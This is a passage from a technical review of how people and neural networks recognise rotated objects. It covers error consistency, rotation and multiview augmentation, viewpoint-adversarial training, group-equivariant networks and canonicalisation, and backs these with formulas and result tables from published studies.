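By this estimate, the five networks recognised about 34% of the rotated objects, people given 40 milliseconds to look recognised about 40%, and people with no time limit recognised about 98%. The estimate is rough for the networks because the wrong name was one that EfficientNet had favoured, and a similar network may choose it over the right one more than half the time.

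The choice of pictures also counts against the networks, as Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the rotations EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on those it had missed, while people did about equally well on both. Misses are much rarer among random rotations than in this set, and the paper puts EfficientNet's failure rate there at 14.5%. Weighting the two groups by that rate gives

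$$0.855 \times 80.0 + 0.145 \times 54.2 \approx 76\%.$$

The true failure rate is probably somewhat higher, but even at 25% the result would be about 74%. The networks would therefore trail people by roughly 23 to 25 points on an unbiased sample of rotations, instead of 32.

The pictures have no backgrounds, which isolates the effect of rotation but leaves out the rooms and clutter in ObjectNet's photographs. People also had two advantages over the vision networks. They had already glimpsed every picture once before the untimed round, though Ollikka and colleagues think this made little difference. They could also look at the two names and reconsider, whereas the networks' scores for the two names were fixed in advance.

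Vision-language models can read both names too, which may be one reason most of them beat the vision networks. The 3D models were available online, so Google may have trained Gemini on pictures of them, which could help explain its near-human score. On the rotations that EfficientNet had missed, changing the wording of the prompt lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on rotated objects, about what guessing would give.

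People's accuracy on rotated objects rose by 19 points when viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds. That is too short for eye movements to help, so Ollikka and colleagues suggest that signals looping back within the visual system help people recognise the objects, or that the brain needs time to gather evidence. The vision networks process a picture in a single pass, so longer viewing doesn't improve their accuracy.

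### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

At 40 milliseconds, people and the five networks have nearly the same accuracy on rotated objects, but they could still be failing on different pictures. Error consistency measures this. For two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

counting a picture as agreement when both are right or both are wrong. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement observed, the measure, known as Cohen's kappa, is

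$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree (both right or both wrong) on 58% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 79%, kappa is 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proved that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce that agreement.

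Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors were more consistent with each other's than with those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. All the networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. Some people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, but the networks did not.

The difference is probably real, but less certain than the test suggests. The test compares 10 pairs of networks with 20 pairs of a network and a group of people, and treats the 30 pairs as independent, although they all involve the same five networks. The picture set also deliberately mixes rotations that are easy and hard for a network, which raises the networks' agreement with each other. Klein and colleagues note that Ollikka and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the interval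 for kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and the rotated set has only 96 pictures.

Kappa is also uninformative when accuracies differ widely. If people are right on 99% of the pictures and a network on 67%, kappa can't exceed about 0.04, even if the network misses every picture that people miss. Comparing networks with people at 40 milliseconds avoids this problem, but Gemini made only about two mistakes on the rotated pictures, too few to compare with anyone's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out more generally that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy nears 100%.

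On a larger set of pictures, *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 for the agreement between people and models. This is well above chance, which fits Mayo and colleagues' finding that pictures people need longer to recognise are also harder for networks. However, people and models still make many different errors.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published results for 2025 or 2026 models on the renderings that Ollikka and colleagues used, although the renderings and code are public. The renderings may also have entered training data by now.

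The nearest broad comparison is *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), which covers three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used 51 tests from clinics and psychology laboratories and compared the models' scores with those of healthy adults. The models were slightly better than people on average at recognising objects, including in tests that vary the view. They did much worse at tasks that seem simpler, such as comparing the lengths of lines or matching partly hidden shapes. Each model scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 16 to 18 of the 50 tests that allowed this comparison.

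Tests of later models mostly measure how well they judge how far something has turned, rather than how well they identify it. In *RotBench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always identified upright photographs as upright, and correctly identified more than 70% of upside-down ones. Models had more trouble with quarter turns. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests similar judgements about objects turned around their upright axis. A model that can't judge how far a kettle has turned may still recognise the kettle, just as people seem to name turned objects without mentally rotating them.

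The best recent vision-language models in the comparison by Bolya and colleagues reach 88% accuracy on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, close to the roughly 90% that online workers scored with 10 seconds to look at each image. But the workers saw tightly cropped images and chose from 50 names, while the models chose from 113, so we can't tell from these figures whether people or models are better.

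### What a fair comparison would fix

People and models would need to see the same pictures, with the same framing, and choose once from the same list of names. The pictures should be a random draw from ObjectNet's overlap classes, with no photographs removed for being unclear and none chosen because a model had failed on them. An equal number of ImageNet pictures from the same classes would show how much of the drop people share:

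$$\text{excess drop} = (\text{model's drop}) - (\text{people's drop}).$$

If people saw 1,000 pictures from each dataset and were right about 95% of the time, the standard error of the drop in their accuracy between the datasets would be about 1 percentage point. Showing them both the whole photographs and the box crops would separate the difficulty of finding the object from the difficulty of recognising it.

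Each person should see each object only once, because the practice effect is specific to the object. The main accuracy figure should come from people with unlimited time, since the question is whether the photographs are recognisable at all. Comparing people's errors with models' errors requires a second round with far more than 96 pictures, flashed so briefly that people are right only about half the time, as Klein and colleagues recommend for interpreting kappa. Because ObjectNet records the rotation assigned to each photograph, the same data would also show whether the poses that slow people down are the ones that models get wrong.

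## Does training on rotated images or many views fix the failures?

If classifiers fail on turned objects because photographers rarely show objects that way, training them on turned objects should help. Rotating existing photographs is easy, but showing an object's other sides requires a turntable, a video or a 3D model. Researchers have tried both. Gains are often large on test pictures that resemble the new training pictures, but only one or two points in the few tests on ObjectNet.

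### Rotating the training pictures

To rotate a picture by an angle $\theta$ about its centre, software moves the pixel at position $(x, y)$ to $(x', y')$, where

$$x' = x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

Rotating an image by 30 degrees moves a pixel from 100 places right of the centre to about 87 places right and 50 up or down, depending on the direction. Like any in-plane rotation, this can show a teapot tilted but can't reveal its base. It also pushes about 15% of a square image out of the frame.

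An object's orientation in a photograph depends on which side faces the camera and how far the object is rotated within the image. Rotating training images changes only the second. If web photographs showed an object from every direction within 30 degrees of level, they would cover half of all viewing directions, since $\sin 30° = 0.5$. Rotating those photographs through a full circle would then cover half of all orientations, while rotating them by at most 30 degrees either way would cover about 8%. The real coverage is lower because photographers favour a few sides, though a network can probably recognise objects from views close to the ones it trained on.

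In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how much training on rotated and shifted images helps. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 24 pixels. In the strictest test, they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each test picture and counted the picture as correct only if the network was right every time.

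| Training | Unaltered pictures | One random turn and shift | All 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random turns and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Random augmentation raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on randomly altered pictures but lowered it by 10 points on ordinary ones, and it hardly changed worst-case accuracy. It worked much better on simpler pictures, with worst-case accuracy rising from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and from 26% to 96% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

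The last row of the table shows a more demanding kind of augmentation. For each training picture, the program makes ten randomly altered copies and updates the network's weights using only the copy with the highest loss. Training takes about six times as long, but accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't fall, so learning from rotated pictures doesn't have to cause the 10-point drop seen with random augmentation. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) takes this approach further on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, another set of small pictures.

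Both studies predate ObjectNet and use only small rotations. Abbas and Deny's *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* gives better evidence of what rotated copies can do at scale, because it tested Noisy Student networks, which Google trained on images that included rotated copies. These networks were very robust to rotation of the whole picture at any angle. They still lost accuracy when only the object turned and the background stayed upright, and they lost more when the object turned in depth. ObjectNet's photographs mostly show tilted objects in upright rooms, so training on rotated photographs prepares a network for a somewhat different change from the one in ObjectNet.

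### Where orientation carries meaning

Rotation can also change the right answer. If a program rotates handwritten digits through any angle, an image that looks like an upright 6 could equally be an upside-down 9, and a classifier can only guess between them. If the two shapes matched exactly and all ten digits were equally common, accuracy could not exceed 90%. Limiting rotation to 30 degrees avoids this problem, and in the experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, augmentation within that limit raised accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits slightly, from 99.3% to 99.5%. The same caution applies to arrows on road signs.

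Household objects rarely change name when turned upside down, so training on images rotated to any angle would do less harm on ObjectNet's classes. It would still remove a useful cue, because an upside-down bowl looks more like a lampshade than an upright one does. Singhal and colleagues note that augmentation in general tends to help rare classes less and can lower accuracy on some other classes.

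### Pulling different views together

Multiview data can show a network the sides that rotated copies leave out. The simplest way to use it is to add the extra views to the training set with the correct label. A more direct way is to add a term to the loss that makes the features of different views of one object more alike. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, write this for vision-language models as

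$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq j'} d(z_{ij}, z_{ij'}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for matching pictures to captions, $z_{ij}$ is the feature vector for view $j$ of object $i$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the second term. The distance $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of two feature vectors.

The invented mug from the discussion of turntable data has features (3, 0) from the front and (3, 2) from the side. The angle between them is about 34 degrees, so $d$ is 0.17. Gradient descent moves each list of features in the direction that lowers $d$ fastest. With a step size of 2, the front view moves to about (3.00, 0.37) and the side view to about (3.17, 1.74). The angle shrinks to 22 degrees and $d$ falls to 0.07. In a real network, the step changes the weights, which shifts the features of other pictures as well as the mug's.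 The network might therefore learn something that carries over to objects it has seen from only one side.

The second term alone would be useless, because a network could reduce it to zero by giving every picture the same features. The caption term prevents this by keeping the features of mugs different from those of teapots.

Ruan and colleagues measured how much the extra term helps beyond the data itself. They started with a large OpenCLIP model that averaged 53.4% on four test sets of unusual views. Training it further on many views with captions raised this to 56.0%, adding a small new module to the network raised it to 57.5%, and adding the term that pulls views together raised it to 62.3%. More than half of the gain came from the extra term.

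### Videos as training data

Yu and colleagues tried the simpler approach of adding frames from MVImgNet's phone videos to ImageNet's training pictures. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on other MVImgNet frames well above the 53.1% it reached without them. The result is weak evidence about viewpoint, because most of MVImgNet's classes are missing from ImageNet and its training and test frames were filmed in the same style. The network could have improved by learning the new classes or the videos' usual framing.

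In 2025, Bolya and colleagues trained their Perception Encoder on much more video, and its ObjectNet score rose by 1.1 points, perhaps partly because of the new captions. That model had much less room to improve than a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

### Combinations of object and angle missing from training

Nobody can photograph every kind of object from every angle, so it matters whether a network that has seen a bus from the front and a tank from the side can recognise the bus from the side. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, using photographs of toy vehicles from the iLab turntable collection. Six kinds of vehicle and six angles gave 36 combinations. They held out six for testing, with each vehicle and each angle appearing in exactly one of the six, and trained networks on varying shares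 of the other 30.

The total number of training pictures stayed at 70,000, so a network trained on 18 combinations got about 3,900 pictures of each, and one trained on all 30 got about 2,300. As the number of combinations rose, accuracy improved substantially on the held-out combinations and fell somewhat on the ones in the training set. The same happened with rendered pictures of five car models and with handwritten digits placed at different positions or sizes. With a fixed number of training pictures, it is therefore better to have fewer pictures of more combinations if the aim is to recognise the held-out combinations.

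Madan and colleagues started with the training angles nearest the missing ones, then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose, so the benefit of training on more combinations did not come simply from seeing closer angles.

The score that Madan and colleagues plotted makes it hard to judge how large the benefit was for naming objects. The networks had to name both the vehicle and its angle, and the score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies. A network with 90% accuracy on the vehicle and 40% on the angle scores $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 60\%$. A rise in the score could come mostly from better guesses about the angle, and they say that the separate accuracies did not always rise steadily.

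A single network trained to report both class and pose also did worse on the missing combinations than a separate network trained for each, even when the separate networks were much smaller. Units that respond to one vehicle regardless of its angle were more common in the separate networks. Training a classifier to report pose as well as class may therefore make it worse at recognising unfamiliar views.

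In these experiments, every kind of vehicle appeared from several angles. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) covers the harder case, in which only some classes vary during training. Models became more robust once a large share of the training objects varied in pose, size or background. But when only some classes varied, the benefit spread only to very similar ones. A network that has seen mugs from all sides might cope better with a measuring cup, but probably not with an iron.

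Neither study used ObjectNet as its test, and the iLab toys always stand upright on the turntable.

### Training on the hardest views

Random views may waste effort on angles that a network already handles. Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training, or VIAT, searches for the angles it gets wrong. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, built it from 1,000 synthetic 3D objects in 100 ImageNet classes, and kept a tenth of the objects for testing. For each object, they trained a neural radiance field, the kind of network that *ViewFool* uses to draw an object from new angles. VIAT then solves

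$$\min_{W}\sum_i \max_{p_i}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\bigl[L\bigl(f_W(R_i(v)),\,y_i\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda H(p_i)\Bigr).$$

$R_i(v)$ is the picture of object $i$ from camera position $v$, $f_W$ is the classifier with weights $W$, $y_i$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The distribution $p_i$ describes where the hard views are. Its entropy $H$ is larger when $p_i$ is more spread out, and including $H$ stops the search from settling on a single hard view.

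The search uses a mixture of 15 Gaussian distributions over camera positions. The program draws 100 positions, renders the pictures, measures the classifier's loss on each, and shifts the distributions towards positions where the loss is high. This takes about three minutes per object, compared with eight hours for *ViewFool*. Training then updates all of the classifier's weights, using 32 ordinary ImageNet pictures for each rendered hard view. In each later round, the program repeats the search for only one object per class. Objects of the same class tend to have similar hard views, so the program can also use one object's distributions for another object in its class.

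The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after ordinary training, after extra training on randomly chosen views of the same objects, and after VIAT.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Random views | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same 100 classes | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Hardest views of new synthetic objects | 9.0% | 33.5% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-V, rendered hard views | 28.2% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
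| CO3D, walk-around videos | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| ObjectNet | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 45.1% | 45.1% | 46.5% |

VIAT gained 51 points on the kind of picture it trained on, without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs, but only 1.5 points on ObjectNet, where training on random views gained 0.1. The 1.5 points may have little to do with pose, because accuracy rose by the same amount on ImageNet-R, which tests changes of artistic style. On Objectron, a set of videos of real objects, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras.

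VIAT may have gained little on ObjectNet because it trained on only 900 synthetic objects. It also had few views of their undersides, because the multiview pictures used to build the radiance fields were taken from the upper hemisphere. Training on new views also doesn't help with objects that are small in the frame, which may have limited the gain too. Testing the same networks on Borji's box crops would show whether framing hid a larger benefit.

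In a longer paper, Ruan and colleagues applied VIAT to eight networks and tested them on ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of 100,000 hard views. Five convolutional networks gained 14 to 24 points and three transformers gained 44 to 64. These figures probably overstate VIAT's benefit. ImageNet-V+ shows the same 1,000 synthetic objects that VIAT's training set was drawn from, and Ruan and colleagues do not mention removing the training objects from the test. The search for the benchmark's hard views also targeted a ViT-B/16, one of the three transformers, so that network's starting score of 11.8% is unusually low.

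They also calculated how far the camera can move with the prediction guaranteed to stay the same, using a version of each classifier that averages its answers over slightly different camera positions. VIAT raised the average guaranteed distance for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150, where 0.1 corresponds to turns of roughly 3, 18 and 7 degrees about the three axes. This is an improvement close to an ordinary view, but ObjectNet's random rotations are far larger.

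### Many views for vision-language models

*Omniview-Tuning* applies the same idea to CLIP-style models with far more data. Ruan and colleagues collected 4.6 million captioned images of about 95,000 objects, roughly half renderings and half frames from MVImgNet's videos. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it often misnamed objects in unusual views, so the researchers gave it the correct class each time.

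Before each round of training, the program averages the features of each object's views, giving more weight to views with close neighbours. It then picks the five views furthest from this average and trains the model to move only their features towards it. This avoids comparing every pair of views, which would be slow because 100 views of an object make 4,950 pairs. The text encoder stays fixed. In the image encoder, training changes only small added matrices and the new module, about 12 million of the largest model's 428 million parameters.

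Choosing the furthest views made little difference in a test on the smallest model. Five randomly chosen views per object gave 51.5 to 51.9% on the sets of unusual views, compared with 52.6% for the furthest five.

The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a small and a large OpenCLIP model and for a large MetaCLIP, a newer model of the same type.

| Test pictures | OpenCLIP, small | OpenCLIP, large | MetaCLIP, large |
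|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.3 | +2.1 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, tiny pictures | −10.8 | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.8 | −1.3 | −4.5 |
| ImageNet-R | −10.7 | −3.2 | −4.8 |
| ImageNet-V+, rendered hard views | +22.4 | +16.6 | +9.0 |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses in photographs | +5.9 | +4.9 | −1.9 |

The researchers describe the loss on other kinds of picture as minimal, an average of 2.6 points for the small OpenCLIP model. But that model lost about 8 points on sketches and 11 on art, and the average is smaller partly because it gained 8 points on another test set. Larger models lost less. The ImageNet gains may come partly from ImageNet's own training pictures, which the researchers mixed in.

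The largest improvements are again on ImageNet-V+, but the training collection includes objects from the set used to make that benchmark, so the models had probably seen some of the test objects. The results on real photographs are more informative. Both OpenCLIP models improved by about 5 or 6 points, while MetaCLIP, which was already the strongest on unusual poses, got slightly worse. This suggests that many-view training helps most when a model's original training data covered few views, though three models are too few to establish that. Ruan and colleagues did not test any of the three on ObjectNet.

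Singhal and colleagues (2025) alter the test picture rather than the network. The classifier receives a generated view that looks more typical, as judged by CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers concede that this can't fully work for changes of viewpoint, because a generator has to invent any side that the photograph doesn't show. Their viewpoint tests used renderings and CO3D videos.

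### Would many views of a few objects help with the rest?

It is feasible to film a few hundred objects from all sides, but not every kind of object. Such filming is therefore most useful if what a network learns from it carries over to classes it has seen only from the usual side. The 2022 study of natural variation suggests that it mostly doesn't. The results on missing combinations are more hopeful because every class in those experiments had appeared from several angles.

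A direct test could randomly split the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet into two halves. Researchers would film ten objects from each class in one half, turning each object by hand to show the camera every side, including the base. They would train one network on ImageNet plus these frames, and a second on ImageNet plus the same number of frames of the same objects in the same rooms, all from the usual side. Comparing the two networks would separate the effect of new views from the effect of more household phone pictures. Repeating the experiment with the halves swapped would show whether the result depends on which classes were filmed.

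The experiment would use ObjectNet only for testing, which its licence allows. Each half has about 9,300 photographs, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points for a network that is right 30% of the time. Training each network several times would show how much of any difference comes from chance in training. Scoring the networks on the box crops as well as the whole photographs would keep small objects from hiding a gain.

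If accuracy rose by 10 points on the filmed classes and hardly at all on the others, many-view training would work only for filmed classes. A similar rise on both halves would mean the network had learned something general about how objects look when they turn. If neither half improved, ten objects per class might be too few, so it would be worth repeating the test with 50 before concluding that unfamiliar sides cause little of the drop.

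## Does building rotation into the network fix the failures?

A network trained on rotated pictures has to learn the effects of rotation from examples. Researchers can instead design a network whose structure determines how it responds to rotation, whatever pictures it was trained on. This works exactly for quarter turns of a flat picture, but it doesn't extend to objects rotated in depth, which are common in ObjectNet.

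### Invariance and equivariance

Let $x$ be a picture, $g$ a transformation such as a quarter turn, and $gx$ the transformed picture. A function $f$ is invariant if

$$f(gx) = f(x),$$

so that turning the picture leaves the output alone. It is equivariant if

$$f(gx) = g'f(x),$$

where $g'$ is a known change to the output that matches $g$. Naming a mug should be invariant to rotation. Drawing an outline round it should be equivariant, because the outline has to turn with the picture. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ changes nothing.

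Only a classifier's final answer needs to be invariant to rotation. Cohen and Welling (2016) argue in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that the earlier layers should be equivariant, because once the orientation of an object's parts is lost, the network can't determine whether they are arranged correctly. If a layer's output records that a spout and a handle are present but not their angles, a teapot and a box of broken crockery can produce the same output.

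An ordinary convolutional network already slides each small filter over the whole picture, so moving a teapot to the right moves the filter's responses to the right, apart from effects at the picture's borders. Rotating the teapot doesn't simply rotate the responses, because a filter that responds to horizontal edges stops responding when the same edge is vertical.

### Group convolution for quarter turns

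Cohen and Welling's solution is to apply every filter in four orientations. Take a filter of two by two weights that responds to a bright area above a dark one, and turn it anticlockwise three times:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network computes a filter's response to a patch of four pixels by multiplying each of the filter's weights by the brightness of the pixel under it and adding up the results. In this example, bright pixels are 1 and dark ones are 0.

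| Patch | Filter at 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row bright | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Same patch after a quarter turn (left column bright) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

An ordinary layer has only the first filter, whose response falls from 2 to 0 when the patch turns. With all four filters, both rows contain the same numbers, shifted by one place. This shift is the $g'$ in the definition. On a full image, each filter produces a map of responses, and rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each map and moves it to the next orientation.

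The next layer therefore receives four maps for every filter, and its own filters need a set of weights for each of the four. To rotate such a filter, the software turns each set of weights and moves it along one place. The response at $g$, which now stands for a position and an orientation together, is

$$[f \star \psi](g) = \sum_{h}\sum_{k} f_k(h)\,\psi_k(g^{-1}h),$$

where $h$ runs over all positions and orientations and $k$ over the different kinds of feature. After the last layer, the network keeps the largest of the four responses at each place, which in the table is 2 for both patches.

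The four copies share their weights, so the network learns a pattern once and recognises it in four orientations. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights about the same, but such a network still does roughly four times as many multiplications as the original.

The first test used randomly rotated handwritten digits, on which an ordinary seven-layer network had an error rate of 5.03% and the group version 2.28%. A version that kept only the largest response after every layer, rather than just at the end, got 3.21%, which supports the argument for preserving orientation. Building in quarter turns and mirror images cut a 44-layer ResNet's error on CIFAR-10 from 9.45% to 6.46%. With shifted and mirrored training pictures, the error fell less, from 5.61% to 4.94%.

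CIFAR-10's objects are mostly upright, as Cohen and Welling point out, so the gain there from building in rotation can't come from recognising turned objects. Even a picture of an upright car contains edges, corners and textures in many orientations, and sharing weights across rotations probably helps the network learn those. A better score on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognise objects in unusual poses.

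### Equivariant networks on ImageNet

The same caution applies to recent networks that use the idea on ImageNet, where the main benefit has been reduced computation. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) built quarter turns and mirror images into vision transformers. Their largest networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 40% less computation. In one variant, the later layers don't have this constraint.

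Other networks have only mirror symmetry built in. The most accurate network in *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) is again a hybrid, with the constraint in its first half, and the smaller constrained networks did worse than ordinary ones. In *Platonic Transformers* (2025), an ordinary transformer with 79 million weights scored 79.53% on ImageNet. A constrained one with half as many weights scored 79.17%, and widening it to 79 million raised that to 80.41%. If the usual relationship between the two test sets holds, a one-point gain on ImageNet would mean a gain of roughly one point on ObjectNet.

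### Why turning an object in depth is different

Software can rotate a picture a quarter turn by moving its pixels, but it can't turn the object in depth this way, because that would reveal surfaces the picture doesn't show.

Consider a mug whose handle points directly away from the camera, and a cup of the same shape and colour with no handle. Their photographs are identical. Turn both objects by 180 degrees and one photograph shows a handle while the other doesn't. A rule for computing the new photograph from the old one would have to turn a single picture into two different ones. In symbols, if $P(o)$ is the picture of object $o$, equivariance needs a rule $T_g$ such that

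$$P(go) = T_g\bigl(P(o)\bigr)$$

for every object. Here $P(\text{mug}) = P(\text{cup})$ but $P(g\,\text{mug}) \neq P(g\,\text{cup})$, so no such rule exists. Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, make the same point about their own rotation-equivariant transformer. A photograph is a flat projection, and the only rotation it preserves is the one about the axis pointing out of the picture.

The obstacle to building in rotation is the use of photographs, and it disappears when the network receives an object's three-dimensional shape instead. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) reports results for networks that classify objects from a cloud of points on their surface. One such network, DGCNN, was trained on objects turned only about the vertical axis. It scored 90.3% on test objects turned the same way and 33.8% on test objects turned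 in any direction. With a small added network that first turned each cloud to a standard orientation, it scored 90.2% in both cases.

ObjectNet's photographs add a further difficulty because an object can be rotated while its background stays upright, as when a kettle lies on its side in a kitchen. Group convolution's guarantee about the final answer holds only when the whole image rotates. The features inside the kettle's outline still change predictably, but the network has to combine them with features from a room that hasn't rotated.

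Some researchers try to learn the missing rule instead. They train a network on pairs of pictures of the same object to learn an operation on its internal features that represents the rotation. According to Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, these methods generalise 3D rotations to new classes of object to some extent. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) compares such operations to people's ability to imagine an object from another side. The operations can't determine whether the hidden side has a handle, but they can learn what is likely.

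### Turning the picture before classifying it

Canonicalisation leaves the classifier as it is and turns each picture to a familiar orientation first. A function $c$ estimates how far the picture has turned, software undoes that turn, and an ordinary classifier $p$ names the result:

$$f(x) = p\bigl(c(x)^{-1}x\bigr).$$

If turning the picture $x$ by $g$ always changes the estimate $c(x)$ by $g$ as well, so that $c(gx) = g\,c(x)$, then $c(gx)^{-1}gx = c(x)^{-1}g^{-1}gx = c(x)^{-1}x$. The classifier receives the same picture either way, so its answer can't change.

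Mondal and colleagues used a small group-convolutional network for $c$, with eight rotations 45 degrees apart. They found that the condition on $c$ isn't enough, because a function that turns every picture upside down also satisfies it. A classifier trained on upright photographs then does badly. So they added a penalty for rotating the training pictures, most of which are already upright.

The table shows a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes.

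| Second round of training | Upright pictures | Average over eight rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with small tilts | 85.8% | 44.9% |
| Rotated copies, any angle | 80.2% | 74.1% |
| Rotated copies, the same eight angles | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Canonicaliser without the penalty | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Canonicaliser with the penalty | 83.4% | 82.1% |

The canonicaliser is the best of these on rotated pictures, but training on the eight angles that appear in the test comes within 2.4 points of it. On the two other datasets tested, the gap was 1 point or less for the same network. The guarantee matters more for very large models that are expensive to retrain. For Segment Anything, a model from Meta that outlines objects, the canonicaliser added 0.3% to the number of weights and 7.3% to the running time, and it removed almost all of the loss from quarter turns.

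The method depends on how well the small network finds the upright position. When Mondal and colleagues used an even smaller one with Mask R-CNN, an older model for outlining objects, the score on unrotated pictures fell from 45.6 to 35.8. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) drops the requirement that this network be equivariant. Instead, the network scores every rotated copy of the picture and the software keeps the best, which takes less computation than running the large model on every copy.

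### Canonicalising with models trained on the web

Singhal and colleagues avoid training a canonicaliser by using existing models to pick the version of the test picture that looks most typical. For rotation, their method, FoCAL, chooses among eight orientations spaced 45 degrees apart. For viewpoint, a program called TRELLIS builds a 3D model from the single photograph, and FoCAL renders it from up to 60 directions at 30-degree intervals.

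Part of the ranking comes from CLIP. If $s_c$ is the similarity between the picture and class name $c$, the score is

$$E_{\text{CLIP}} = \operatorname{mean}_c(s_c) - \tfrac12 \max_c(s_c),$$

and lower is better. Suppose there are three class names. An upright teapot has similarities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.15, which gives 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. The same teapot on its side has 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18, which gives 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09, so FoCAL picks the upright one. The other part comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The software adds random noise to the candidate, has the generator estimate the noise, and measures the error, which tends to be smaller for pictures like those it trained on. FoCAL adds the two scores with fixed weights, though Singhal and colleagues used only the CLIP part for rotation on ImageNet, to save computing.

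| Classifier | Upright, alone | Upright, with FoCAL | Randomly rotated, alone | Randomly rotated, with FoCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% |

FoCAL sometimes turns upright pictures the wrong way, which lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on them by nearly 9 points. By these figures, it raises that network's overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the pictures come from the randomly rotated set. For CLIP the threshold is about 22%. Singhal and colleagues suggest checking first whether a picture is upright, and a preliminary version of the check was right 95% of the time.

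The viewpoint results look much larger, but most of the gain came from replacing the hardest view with almost any other. On renderings from Objaverse, a fine-tuned CLIP was right on 12% of the objects when it saw each one from its hardest angle. A generated view chosen at random raised this to 56%, and FoCAL, which chooses the most typical view, raised it to 62%. FoCAL's advantage was clearer on average over all angles, 79.5% against 67.8%.

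The CO3D test has the same weakness. Singhal and colleagues selected video frames for which the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 30%. On its own, the classifier labelled 5.7% of these frames correctly. FoCAL raised this to 49.5%, but just rotating each frame by a random angle raised it to 38.8%.

Choosing among eight rotations takes eight times as much computation as running CLIP once, or about half a second per picture. Changing the viewpoint takes about 13 seconds, nearly half of it spent building the 3D model.

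### When an ordinary network can learn a symmetry

Perin and Deny tested, in a simple case, whether a network that sees some objects from every side can learn what rotation does in general and apply that to other objects. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and trained three ordinary networks on all of them except the upright copies of one digit, such as the 5. The networks did well on new pictures of the kinds they had seen but far worse on upright 5s, although they had seen every other digit upright. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but adding more angles did, and with enough angles the networks recognised the missing pose.

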